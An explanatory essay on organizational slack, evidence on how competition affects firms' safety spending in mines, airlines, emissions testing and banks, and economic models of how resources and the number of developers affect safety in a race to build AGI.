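Hanson is also less enthusiastic about abundance than Mowshowitz is about slack. According to First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association*, he called our era the most "deluded and unadaptive" ever, and complained that people spend vast sums on medicine that doesn't help. He disagrees with Mowshowitz about spare resources much as Jensen disagrees with Cyert and March. Freedom from pressure lets people act on their values, but it also protects them from the consequences of their mistakes. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written shortly before the essay's fifteenth anniversary, Hanson says he had not thought enough about how painful a return to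 stronger selection might be.

### The eye that needs three parts

Alexander's *Studies On Slack* (2020) takes the term from Mowshowitz but applies it to evolution, where it means weak competition. He imagines a planet of eyeless animals on which an eye has three parts that must evolve in order. Each part requires the animal to eat 1 percent more food, and none is of any use until all three are present. A complete eye would be a great advantage, but an animal with one or two parts is worse off than its blind neighbors. (On Earth, he notes, biologists believe that each step toward the eye was useful in itself.)

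How much harm the extra 1 percent does depends on how hard the animals compete for food. In a famine, an animal might lose a fifth of its surviving offspring because of it, while in a time of plenty it might make almost no difference. Suppose each part reduces the number of surviving offspring by a fixed percentage, and each birth has a one-in-a-million chance of adding the next part. If the loss is 1 percent, an animal with the first part has on average 0.99 offspring that inherit it, then 0.99² grandchildren, and so on. Its line therefore averages 1/0.01 = 100 animals, including the first. An animal with two parts loses 2 percent, so its line averages 50.

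| Offspring lost per part | Average line with one part | Average line with two parts | Rough chance that a line with one part produces a full eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 animals | 2.5 animals | 1 in 80 billion |
| 1% | 100 animals | 50 animals | 1 in 200 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 animals | 500 animals | 1 in 2 million |

When the loss is ten times smaller, the full eye is 100 times more likely, because the line has to survive two stages at a disadvantage. In perfect competition, the first animal with one part would die without offspring. But with no competition, an animal with a full eye would leave no more offspring than a blind one, so eyes would not spread. Alexander concludes that an intermediate level of competition is best, as Nohria and Gulati concluded about slack inside firms.

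He finds a similar pattern of protection followed by competition in the car industry, though he asks readers who know more to correct him. After the Second World War, Japan put high tariffs on foreign cars, which gave Toyota time to develop new methods while its cars were still inferior. American tariffs were low enough for the improved cars to win customers in the United States, and American carmakers eventually had to copy Toyota's methods.

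Unlike animals, firms can borrow against future success. An inventor who needs ten years and $10 million can ask investors for the money, but a species evolving an eye can't get food in advance. A firm can therefore survive a long unprofitable period, even in a harsh market, if it can persuade investors that its plan will work. So the eye example is a better guide to projects that investors can't judge than to those they can.

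### Solar flares and common rules

Another example in *Studies On Slack* is closer to a safety precaution than the eye is. On a second imaginary planet, a solar flare occasionally kills every animal without a magnetic shield. A shielded animal needs 1 percent more food, and the shield does nothing between flares, so unshielded animals gradually replace shielded ones. If one animal in a million starts out unshielded and the ratio of unshielded to shielded animals grows by 1 percent each generation, unshielded animals will be the majority after about 1,400 generations. When the flare comes, nearly all the animals die.

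Weaker selection delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. If the advantage were only 0.1 percent, the takeover would need about 14,000 generations. A flare might come before then, while many shielded animals are still alive. By analogy, slack could help firms keep an existing precaution for longer, but it would give them no reason to adopt a new one. Unlike animals, managers can foresee a disaster and spend spare money to prevent it, but if they don't expect one, they will probably spend the money on something else.

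No animal can solve the problem by choosing to compete less, because its rivals would take its food. Alexander argues that evolution can solve it when competition happens at two levels and the higher level sets rules for the lower one. Cells in a body, for example, would leave more descendants in the short run if they divided without limit, but bodies whose cells did so would die of cancer. Selection among bodies has therefore favored immune systems that destroy such cells. Similarly, competition among companies may favor those that reward good work over office politics, and competition among universities may favor those that protect researchers from constant review.

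This argument shows how competition between firms could create slack for the people inside them, but not how a whole industry could get slack, because nothing in that case corresponds to the body. If every refinery cuts maintenance to match its rivals, there may be no better-maintained set of refineries to replace them. Countries compete and sometimes copy each other's regulations, but they are few and change slowly. If one disaster could harm all of them, there would also be no unharmed group left for the others to learn from.

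Readers who commented on *Studies On Slack* also found historical problems. One pointed out that universities existed for centuries before tenure, which spread largely because teachers organized to demand it, so selection among universities can't be the main explanation for tenure. The same reader corrected Alexander's account of a 1970s experiment in which researchers selected groups of beetles for small populations. Alexander says the beetles became cannibals, but only some groups became more cannibalistic, while others matured more slowly or had fewer young. Selection between groups partly worked as the researchers intended, at least when they enforced it in a laboratory.

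Alexander had already conceded that good rules might not evolve, and claimed only that two levels of competition make them possible. For an industry, it is more practical for a government to foresee the danger and impose a common rule. That depends on the government's political judgment, which the evolutionary analogy does little to help predict.

### Slack without direction

Another criticism in the comments is that the eye example makes the search look too easy. Its animals can only move toward an eye or away from it, but a real organism can change in hundreds of thousands of ways. If each of the three steps required one particular mutation out of 1,000 equally likely ones, only one sequence in a billion would produce an eye. Weak selection lets animals survive the wrong steps but doesn't make the right ones more likely. On this view, the small benefits of a partial eye matter mainly because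 they steer evolution toward a complete one.

The critic applied the same argument to research. Alexander credits the inventions of Bell Labs and Xerox's research center to the monopolies that funded them, since a firm without rivals can wait 20 years for a return. The critic replied that most research directions are useless, and that these laboratories succeeded largely because they worked on things their businesses needed. Other readers defended slack, saying the laboratories hired exceptionally talented people and let them choose what to work on. The critic agreed that this could work, but considered it another way of selecting research directions.

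A passage that one commenter attributed to a president of Bell Labs supports both sides, because it describes researchers who had time to explore, but only a limited amount. If a scientist's new work looked promising, others joined in. If it didn't, the company eventually asked the scientist to return to its main work or leave.

Someone else suggested that slack might be less necessary because so many changes are possible. An animal is stuck only if every possible change makes it worse off, which becomes less likely as the number of possible changes grows. If so, evolution can often go around an obstacle that it could cross only under weak selection.

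The inventions of famous monopolies are also weak evidence that monopoly helps research, because a monopoly gets the credit for everything its industry invents. One comment compares a single company that produces 10 inventions a year with ten companies that produce 2 each. After ten years the monopoly has produced 100 inventions and each of the ten companies only 20, but together the ten have produced 200.

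### Three meanings of one word

Cyert and March, Mowshowitz and Alexander are describing different things, and any of them can exist without the others.

| Meaning of slack | Who has it | What removes it | Case in which the other two are absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus beyond required payments (Cyert and March) | A firm | Lower revenue, or members who demand more | An airline in a market where many firms fail each year overpays its pilots under a contract its managers can't change, and has no other money to spare |
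| Absence of binding constraints (Mowshowitz) | A person or other agent | Deadlines, debts, rules or rivals that limit real choices | A welder at a nearly bankrupt shipyard, in an industry full of failing yards, has savings and other job offers, so she can refuse unsafe work |
| Weak selection (Alexander) | A population | Stronger competition to survive | A government never closes a hospital, but pays each one the bare minimum and dictates how staff spend every hour |

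The three kinds of slack often occur together. Where selection is weak, inefficient firms survive and can accumulate a surplus, which gives their managers more choices. But the airline's managers don't benefit from its surplus, and an exhausted nurse doesn't benefit from the hospitals' security. So evidence about one kind of slack isn't necessarily evidence about another.

Alexander uses "slack" in more than one sense. He introduces it as the absence of competition, but when he asks why nobody builds an aircraft factory to challenge Boeing, he uses it to mean the money a challenger needs to survive the years before the factory makes a profit. Jeff Bezos might have enough of that money, even though he would face no less competition than anyone else.

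In the longest critical comment on *Studies On Slack*, a reader complains that slack can explain almost anything. If a company fails, a writer can say it had too little slack, too much, or the wrong amount at the wrong level. The reader gives the example of a student who learns faster with one strict tutor and so hires strict tutors for every subject, but then learns far more slowly because of the combined stress. Less slack helped in one subject but harmed the student overall, so a writer who knows the result can always find a level at which slack seems to explain it. The reader still thinks the idea is useful for suggesting hypotheses.

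According to the philosophical defense of Mowshowitz's definition, too much precision can cut off useful associations. That is reasonable for a word meant to help people notice a problem, but it doesn't help anyone test a claim about what causes accidents. A researcher who wants to know whether competition reduces slack has to decide whose slack to measure. To measure a firm's surplus, she could compare its payments with the least its members would accept, as far as anyone can estimate that. To measure engineers' freedom to act, she could ask what they would do with an extra week, or whether they could stop production without losing their jobs. To measure selection on an industry, she could count how many firms close each year and check whether the least efficient ones close first.

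## When competition removes slack, and when it removes safety

The claim that competition makes firms dangerous usually rests on four premises:

1. Competition pushes profits down toward the least a firm needs to survive.
2. Firms respond by cutting slack.
3. Firms pay for safety out of slack, so it isn't among the costs they have to meet.
4. Customers, insurers, courts and regulators don't punish the cut in time.

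If one of these is false in some industry, the argument fails there, although competition might still harm safety in another way. A grocery chain in a price war may lay off half its head office staff but will keep refrigerating its meat, because spoiled meat would drive customers away within a week.

### How much profit survival requires

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) did much to develop the idea that markets select firms as nature selects animals. Whatever their managers intended, firms that lose money disappear and the profitable ones remain. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Soon the only travelers still moving are those who picked that road by luck, though they look far-sighted.

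Alchian claimed that a competitive firm needs a positive profit, which is weaker than the conclusion economists often draw, that it must earn the highest profit possible. To earn a positive profit, a firm has to do better than its actual rivals, "even if all the competitors loaf", so competition cuts slack only as far as the leanest serious rival has cut it. If every refinery in a market employs two safety engineers, none is at a disadvantage. The pressure starts when one refinery manages with a single engineer and lowers its prices.

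Selection also acts on the profits firms actually earn, which can differ from their expected profits. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million a year and removes a 1 in 500 annual chance of a disaster that would cost the firm $1 billion. It prevents an average of $2 million a year in losses, so even a selfish owner should pay for it. But about 98 out of 100 firms that go without it will get through ten years with no disaster, and each will have saved $10 million. Alchian argued that managers who can't calculate the best policy copy whatever the successful firms have in common, which in this industry would be going without the precaution.

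A long record of survival is also weak evidence that a firm is careful. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops once the loser of the first toss has drawn level. If they toss once a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years. Similarly, a firm that has gone a century without an explosion may be very careful, or it may be one of the lucky ones among many that started.

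The premise about profits is weakest where rivals are few or investors are patient. A firm whose backers will cover its losses for a decade can survive that long without profit, and its slack depends on how much money they are willing to give it.

### The evidence that competition cuts slack

By 1966, economists had estimated that high prices under monopoly cost the United States less than a tenth of 1 percent of national output. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that the larger loss came from firms letting their costs rise when they were under no pressure to control them. He called this loss X-inefficiency.

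Leibenstein's main evidence came from advisers the International Labour Organization had sent to factories in Asia and the Middle East. They rearranged machines, changed working methods or altered how workers were paid, mostly without new equipment. Labor costs per unit fell by 9 percent at a furniture maker in Malaya and by 43 percent in refrigerator assembly in Israel, and cuts of more than 25 percent were common. When advisers returned to some of the firms in India and Pakistan, managers had gone back to the old methods. Those managers knew how to cut costs but apparently had no pressing reason to. Leibenstein conceded that nobody had established whether the factories were typical.

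He also offered a model in which an industry with many firms can stay inefficient because each firm judges its own costs by the industry's average in the previous period. Suppose every firm settles for a unit cost of 45 plus half of the previous period's average. If the average starts at 100, it falls to 95, then 92.5, and eventually levels off at 90, even if a determined firm could produce for 80.

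According to Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, the article set off a "firestorm of criticism", led by George Stigler of the University of Chicago. Stigler objected that a worker who takes things easy is enjoying leisure, so what looks like waste benefits the worker. A similar objection applies to safety, because a repair crew that works slowly may be resting or may be checking its work twice, and output per hour is equally low in both cases.

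Later researchers had better data. Nickell (1996), in *Competition and Corporate Performance*, followed about 670 British companies and found that productivity grew significantly faster where a company had more competitors or smaller profits above the normal level. He was cautious, calling the theoretical reasons to expect this not overwhelming and the earlier evidence weak. Lenders and shareholders can also apply pressure. Dryden, Nickell and Nicolitsas (1996), in *What makes firms perform well?*, studied around 580 British manufacturers and found that productivity also grew faster at those with heavier interest payments relative to cash flow, and at those with a dominant outside shareholder from the financial sector. Dryden and colleagues saw some signs that lenders and large shareholders could substitute for competition, as Jensen's argument about debt would suggest.

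An industry's productivity can grow faster because its slack firms close, even if no firm cuts its slack. Disney, Haskel and Heden separated the two effects in British manufacturing between 1980 and 1992. Entry, closure and shifts in market share accounted for half of the growth in output per worker and 90 percent of the growth in total factor productivity, which also allows for capital and materials. Much of this came from companies that had several plants and replaced an unproductive one with a productive one. Competition also had a large effect on how much the surviving plants reorganized.

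Giroud and Mueller (2010) studied laws passed by many American states between 1985 and 1991 that made hostile takeovers harder and so protected managers from one kind of pressure. In industries with little competition, operating performance fell after the laws passed, while wages and overhead costs rose. Firms in competitive industries showed no significant change. Managers whose firms had few rivals seem to have used their new security to make life easier for themselves and their staff.

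### The iron ore mines

*What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz, 2005) provides the most detailed case. For nearly a century, shipping costs had kept foreign iron ore out of the steel mills around the Great Lakes. In the early 1980s, steel production collapsed in the United States and Europe, and Brazilian mines began offering ore in Chicago for well below the local price. Owners mothballed a quarter of Minnesota's mines and considered closing the rest for good.

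Output per hour of work in the American and Canadian mines doubled within a few years, after hardly changing in the previous decade. Schmitz found that most of the gain came from changes in work rules. The technology was nearly the same, the workers were about as skilled as before, and closing the worst mines contributed little, in contrast to what Disney and colleagues found for British manufacturing.

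Under the old rules, a machine operator could not replace a fuse or tighten a bolt. The operator had to wait for a repair crew, whose members were divided into almost 30 classifications, so a welder might have to wait for a pipefitter. Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, estimated that for every five operators it allowed to look after their own machines, it would need two fewer repair workers. Repair staff worked 50 to 55 percent of all hours at Minntac before the crisis and about 28 percent afterward. Total employment halved over the same period while output recovered to its old level, so repair hours per ton fell by nearly three-quarters.

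Much of what the mines lost was slack in Cyert and March's original sense: payments to members of the coalition beyond what was needed to keep them in it. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2013) describes how owners and unions divided a surplus that existed because the mines had no competition. Local towns also took a share through a production tax of about 10 percent of mine value, which they cut in the 1980s. One mine closed in 1986 and reopened four years later without a union. Its output per hour was soon four times its 1980 level, while the other surviving mines had at most tripled theirs.

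Competition is not the only cause of cuts of this kind. At Robe River in Australia, new owners replaced the senior managers and abolished similar work rules, although the Australian industry faced no crisis at the time.

Repair hours at Minntac fell by three-quarters, which would alarm an investigator who had worked on Texas City. That alarm could easily be misplaced, since operators took over many small jobs and the crews spent less time waiting. But productivity figures can't show whether the mine also lost safety work. If crews had spent some of the missing hours finding cracks before they became serious, cutting those hours would have improved the figures just the same, and it would have taken years for anyone to notice the difference.

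### Why competition may leave managers with more slack

Economists have had trouble proving, even in theory, that competition makes managers work harder. *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme* (Hart, 1983) presents a model in which it does. Suppose a new process lowers costs for every firm. Firms run by profit-maximizing owners expand, and prices fall. If costs had fallen at only one firm, a lazy manager there could have used the saving to work less. When costs fall everywhere, that manager needs most of the saving to match the lower prices.

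In *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, Scharfstein (1988) changed the model's assumption about what managers want and found that competition could increase managerial slack. Neither the original assumption nor his is obviously right, and he concluded that economists did not yet understand how competition affects incentives.

Schmidt (1997), in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, identified two opposing effects of competition on managers' effort. More competition makes the firm likelier to close, so managers work harder to prevent that. It also reduces the firm's profits, which may leave the owners with less to gain from paying for effort. For example, an idea that saves $1 a unit is worth $1 million a year to a firm that sells a million units a year. If new rivals take nine-tenths of its customers, the same idea is worth $100,000, which may not cover the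 bonus needed to get a manager to pursue it. In Schmidt's own example, effort rises as the first rivals enter a monopoly's market and eventually falls when competition becomes too intense.

Competition can also increase slack. *Competition, managerial slack, and corporate governance* (Golan, Parlour and Rajan, 2015) presents a model in which competition makes it harder for owners to tell from a firm's results what its manager did, so it costs them more to obtain effort. The firm's value may rise even while slack rises, so a researcher who looks only at value can miss the increase in slack.

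The data favor the ordinary view that competition reduces slack over the models' more surprising possibilities, at least for firms that were well protected to begin with, as the iron ore mines had been for almost a century. Nobody has shown that adding a rival to an already crowded market reduces slack comparably, and Schmidt's example suggests it might increase it.

### Airlines after 1978

Whether cuts in slack reach safety depends on whether safety spending counts as slack or as a required payment in Cyert and March's equation. It is a required payment if a member of the coalition would withdraw without the precaution, and a firm in trouble then has to cut something else.

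American airlines are the best-known test. In 1978 Congress began to abolish federal control of fares and routes, which had sheltered the established airlines for forty years. New airlines entered, and inflation-adjusted fares fell. Pan Am and Eastern went out of business in 1991, and United, Delta and American each went through bankruptcy in the next two decades. Competition had pushed profits down to the level airlines needed to survive, and sometimes below it. Yet accident rates kept falling. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person.

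Congress had deregulated prices and left safety rules alone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still set how often airlines had to inspect engines and how long pilots could fly without rest, and it could ground any airline that disobeyed. An airline therefore had to spend much of its safety budget to stay in business. Pilots, insurers and passengers also had reasons to insist on safety. Pilots could die in a crash, insurers had to replace the aircraft, and passengers heard about crashes the same day.

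Competition may have harmed safety even though the accident rate fell, because engines, simulators and warning systems were improving anyway, and the rate might have fallen faster under the old rules. Rose's finding that less profitable airlines, especially small ones, had more accidents also suggests that airlines did more for safety than the law required, and cut back when money was short. But cheap fares persuaded some people to fly instead of drive, and driving is much more dangerous per mile. A fair account of deregulation's effect on safety has to include the road deaths it prevented, which airline records leave out.

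The airline ValuJet shows how a precaution can stop being a required cost. It began flying in 1993 with low fares and old aircraft, and paid contractors to do much of its maintenance. In May 1996, one of its planes caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. Workers at a contractor had packed oxygen generators without the safety caps that would have stopped them from igniting, and the generators were loaded into the hold as cargo. Federal investigators blamed the contractor, ValuJet's poor supervision of it, and the FAA, which had not required fire detectors in that kind of hold. ValuJet was punished severely, but only after the crash. The FAA grounded the airline for more than three months, and ValuJet later abandoned its name.

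### Emissions tests

Airline passengers want a safe flight, but drivers who take their cars for emissions testing want to pass even if their cars pollute too much. New York State requires these tests and licenses private garages to do them. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, while other people breathe most of the pollution.

In a 2013 article, Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million of these tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely than isolated garages to lose a customer whose car they had failed, since a driver with several garages to choose from could take next year's test at a more lenient one. The state limited what garages could charge, so they couldn't attract drivers with lower prices, and an illegal pass was one of the few things they could offer instead.

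This differs from the argument about slack because a garage saves almost no money by passing a dirty car, and a garage with plenty of money would have the same reason to do it. The argument requires only that customers fail to punish the lapse, but here they reward it. So competition can remove a safeguard without first removing any slack.

### The dispute over banks

Banks are a harder case, and economists have argued about them for more than thirty years. In 1990 Michael Keeley blamed competition for the many failures of American banks after decades in which few had failed. State and federal rules had once kept new banks and branches out of many local markets, which made a bank's license, or charter, valuable. A bank that failed lost its charter and the future profits that came with it. As the rules relaxed, charters lost value and bankers had less to lose if their banks failed.

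Suppose a bank has equity (the owners' own stake) of 5 and a charter worth 6. It can take a gamble that gains 8 or loses 12 with equal probability, for an average loss of 2. If the gamble fails, the owners lose only their equity and the charter, and deposit insurance pays for the rest. With equity *E* below 12 and charter value *V*, the owners' expected gain is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × (*E* + *V*), which is positive whenever *E* + *V* is less than 8. At first the total is 11, so they decline. If new competition cuts the charter's value to 2, the total falls to 7 and they accept, even though the bank's equity is unchanged.

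The charter protects the public here by giving the bank's owners a reason to be careful. It isn't slack, because they can't use the next decade's profits to cover this year's losses. Competition can remove the owners' reason to be careful even when the bank still has a comfortable reserve.

Keeley tested the idea on large American bank holding companies. He measured market power by how far the market value of a bank's assets exceeded their book value. Banks with more market power held more capital relative to their assets and paid lower interest on large deposits that insurance didn't fully cover, which suggests that big depositors thought them safer. The measure is open to question because investors may value a bank highly for being well run, which probably makes it safer regardless of its market power.

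Boyd and De Nicoló argued the reverse in 2005, by looking at borrowers instead of depositors. Less competition lets banks charge more for loans, and higher interest pushes borrowers toward risk. Suppose a firm borrows 100, has none of its own money at stake, and can choose between two projects. One returns 115 for certain. The other returns 126 or nothing, with equal probability, so it loses money on average. If interest is 3, the firm keeps 12 from the safe project and an average of 11.5 from the risky one. If interest is 6, it keeps 9 from the safe project and an average of 10 from the risky one. The higher rate reduces the risky project's average by less because the firm repays only half the time. The firm therefore chooses the risky project when the bank charges 6, which gives the loan a 50% chance of default.

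Five years later, Martinez-Miera and Repullo pointed out that this leaves out the income from good loans, which banks use to cover losses. Lower interest rates reduce that income as well as the number of bad loans. When they put both effects into one model, the risk of bank failure generally fell as competition increased from a low level, then rose as competition increased further. The income from good loans works like slack in the original sense, and in their model a very competitive market leaves too little of it.

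The evidence from American banking is mixed. Jayaratne and Strahan found in 1998 that when states allowed banks to open branches freely, banks' operating costs and loan losses both fell sharply, as better banks took business from worse ones. Their study and Keeley's covered parts of the same deregulation, and competition may have improved everyday lending while also making a few large gambles more tempting.

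### When all four premises hold

The airlines, garages and banks differ mainly in what a firm loses by dropping a precaution. Suppose dropping it saves the firm *c* a year and brings in *g* a year in extra business, because the firm is now cheaper or faster than its rivals. The annual chance of an accident rises by *p*, and an accident would cost the firm itself *L*. On average, the firm profits from dropping the precaution if *c* + *g* is greater than *p* × *L*.

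The owners of the chemical company in the earlier examples have equity of 40 million. Suppose its second safety engineer costs 0.2 million a year and lowers the annual chance of an explosion by one in 1,000. An explosion would do 1 billion of damage, so her work prevents expected harm of 1 million a year, five times what she costs. But the owners can't lose more than their 40 million, so to them her work is worth only 0.04 million a year. A firm with slack might keep her anyway, but one fighting for survival probably won't.

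Several conditions make such a cut likely. If customers can't observe how safe the work is, they won't pay extra for a careful firm or leave a careless one. If the harm falls on outsiders, *L* is small compared with the real damage, and some customers may prefer the cheaper, more dangerous service. If failures are rare, insurers have few claims on which to base a premium, courts hear from few victims, and managers can persuade themselves that *p* is zero.

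| | Can customers judge safety? | Who is harmed? | When does a failure become visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Poorly, but they hear of every crash | Passengers, crew and the airline itself | The same day |
| Emissions tests | Yes, but they prefer a lenient test | People who breathe the air | Almost never, for a particular garage |
| Banks with insured deposits | They have little reason to try | The insurer, other banks and taxpayers | Often not until a recession |
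| Chemical plants | Buyers of the product rarely ask | Workers, neighbors and the owners | Perhaps after decades |

A large prize for being first affects *g*. Suppose our firm is racing one rival to launch a product worth 500 million to the winner, and the delay from careful inspections would lower its chance of winning from 50 to 45 percent. The delay would cost the firm 25 million on average, or 125 years of the engineer's salary. If both firms skip inspections, the odds return to 50 percent, so neither gains an advantage and both plants are more dangerous. Formal models of AI races begin with a prize of this kind.

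Such a race doesn't depend on the premise about profits. Our firm's 18 million in the bank would pay for the inspections many times over, but it wouldn't recover the weeks lost to them. More financial slack helps a firm that can't afford to be careful, but it does much less for one that can afford it and is afraid of coming second, unless the firm can use the money to speed up the inspections.

### Making the buffer compulsory

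Governments often respond by making the precaution a condition of doing business. If every plant must have two safety engineers, a firm with one can no longer undercut the others, since it can't legally operate. Such a law can change which firms survive without improving any manager's character. Similarly, in Alchian's story, moving the gasoline to a different road changes which travelers get through, even though none of them changes direction.

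Bank capital rules apply this to a financial buffer. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses before depositors or the insurer lose anything. The international standards called Basel III, which followed the 2008 crisis, require a bank's common equity to be at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. In the example of the gamble, suppose the regulator had made the bank whose charter had fallen in value to 2 hold equity of 6 instead of 5. Its owners would have had 8 to lose, as much as they stood to win, so they would have had no reason to accept.

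The requirement raises a bank's funding costs. If a bank must fund 8 percent of its loans with equity instead of 4 percent, and shareholders expect 10 percent a year while lenders accept 4, each 100 of loans costs it another 0.24 a year. It will try to pass this on to borrowers, who would pay about a quarter of a percentage point more. That is probably an overestimate, because a bank with more equity is safer and its shareholders should accept a lower return. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz argued in 2000 that expensive capital also reduces a bank's future profits, and with them the value of its charter. If each extra unit of equity lowered the charter's value by 0.3, it would give the owners in the example only 0.7 more to lose.

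A compulsory buffer is also difficult to use. The economist Charles Goodhart tells of a traveler who arrives late at a railway station and finds one taxi waiting. The driver refuses to take him, because a local rule says that one taxi must always be at the station. A bank that holds exactly the minimum capital is in the same position, since it can't use that capital to absorb a loss without breaking the rule. By Cyert and March's definition, the regulator has turned slack into a required payment, and the bank has none left. Basel III therefore adds a further 2.5 percent that banks may run down in bad times, though they must then restrict dividends and bonuses. During the pandemic in 2020, regulators encouraged banks to draw on such buffers, but many were reluctant.

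Rules can weaken competition too. Suppose a rule requires a second engineer, who costs 0.2 million. Our chemical firm, with sales of 100 million, would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue on the engineer, while a newcomer with sales of 2 million would spend 10 percent. Established firms may welcome such a rule for reasons unrelated to safety, and customers will pay for it through higher prices. Where some rivals are abroad or outside the regulator's reach, business may move to them, as some lending has moved from banks to funds that don't have to meet bank capital rules.

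Whether a rule works then depends on who checks compliance. New York already required an honest emissions test, and the garages broke the rule because drivers chose the inspector and paid the fee. If the state assigned each car to a garage at random, drivers could no longer reward a lenient one, though some would have to travel farther.

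## What models of an AI race say about resources and safety

A firm racing for a large prize may skip inspections it could easily afford, as the chemical company in the last section might. Economists and philosophers have modeled a similar race among developers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. Extra resources make developers safer in some of these models and more reckless in others, depending mainly on who gets the resources and how many rivals are in the race.

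### A lead that pays for safety

Much of this work goes back to a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team has a capability *c*, which stands for the talent, money and other resources that make it fast. It also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A safe win by a rival is worth 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

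Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and each knows the other's. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing safety below *s* − 0.2, and winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − 0.2 to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The follower therefore accepts defeat as long as *s* is no more than 0.2/*e*, and the leader sets its safety at that limit. If losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If *e* is 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent.

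More capability can make this race safer, more dangerous or neither, as the table shows for *e* = 1.

| Change | Capabilities | Lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Leader gains 0.2 | 1.1 and 0.7 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Follower gains 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Both gain 0.2 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Both double | 1.8 and 1.4 | 0.4 | 60% |

Only the lead matters, and it is a kind of slack because it is the amount of speed the leader can give up without losing first place. Doubling both teams' capabilities helps because it doubles the lead without changing how much speed a team gives up for a given level of safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar model, makes the related point that where capabilities can be higher, firms probably have to give up a smaller proportion of their speed for the same safety.

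*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about the price of computing power. A large enough subsidy to one developer can produce as much safety as the government wants, because that developer can then win without neglecting safety. Cheaper computing for everyone can reduce safety if making more powerful systems safe takes enough extra effort. But a government that subsidized one developer would be picking the winner, and rivals would probably lobby for their own subsidies, which would shrink that developer's lead.

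### One budget for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. The paper focuses on "conditional doom risk", the probability of disaster once AGI arrives.

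If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of those resources on speed, and the risk rises. One reason can be seen in a simple contest where a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equal firms goes 10 percent faster, its chance rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, a relative gain of about 5 percent. If one of six equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 16.7 to 18.0 percent, a relative gain of about 8 percent. The loss of safety in the firm's own system is the same in both cases, so a firm with more rivals has more reason to hurry.

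In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on conditional risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, each firm expects to gain when any firm achieves AGI, even after allowing for a possible disaster, and extra resources lower the risk. Above that number, each firm expects to lose, and extra resources raise the risk. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, also reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are fewer firms.

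According to Dziuda, even firms above the critical size race because a disaster would harm them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

A simplified model, which is not theirs, shows how the effect of resources can reverse. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 to a firm, a safe loss 0, and a disaster -1 to every firm. The chance of disaster equals the fraction of its budget that the winner spends on speed. Firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. A lone firm that spent everything on speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI with a small budget, and one year with a budget ten times larger. If every firm chooses its best split between speed and safety given the others' choices, the results are as follows.

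| Number of firms | What a firm expects when AGI arrives (small budgets) | Conditional risk, small budgets | Conditional risk, budgets ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gain of 0.14 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | Loss of 0.15 | 27% | 29% |

With two firms, each expects to gain from AGI and hurries partly because it dislikes waiting. Larger budgets mean AGI will come soon anyway, so hurrying saves less time and each firm spends a larger share on safety. With six firms, each expects AGI to leave it worse off on balance and holds back partly to postpone it. Larger budgets shorten the delay gained by holding back, so firms hold back less.

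The critical size is three only because of the payoffs chosen here. It would be four if a disaster cost each firm half the value of the prize. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for the real industry, so a government can't tell from this result whether today's developers would use extra money safely.

Conditional risk also leaves out how soon a disaster might happen. More resources can make AGI safer but still make the next decade more dangerous, because AGI arrives sooner. In the two-firm example, larger budgets lower the conditional risk from 24 to 21 percent but cut the average wait for AGI from 21 years to just over two, so the chance of a disaster within ten years rises from 9 to 21 percent.

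The researchers find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public AI project can each help in some circumstances. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

### When two firms can hold back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time in response to each other. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety researchers and public institutions can handle, rises at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Only while the more capable firm is above the threshold is there a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall, by less, with its rival's.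 Development costs nothing, so a lack of money never forces either firm to compromise on safety.

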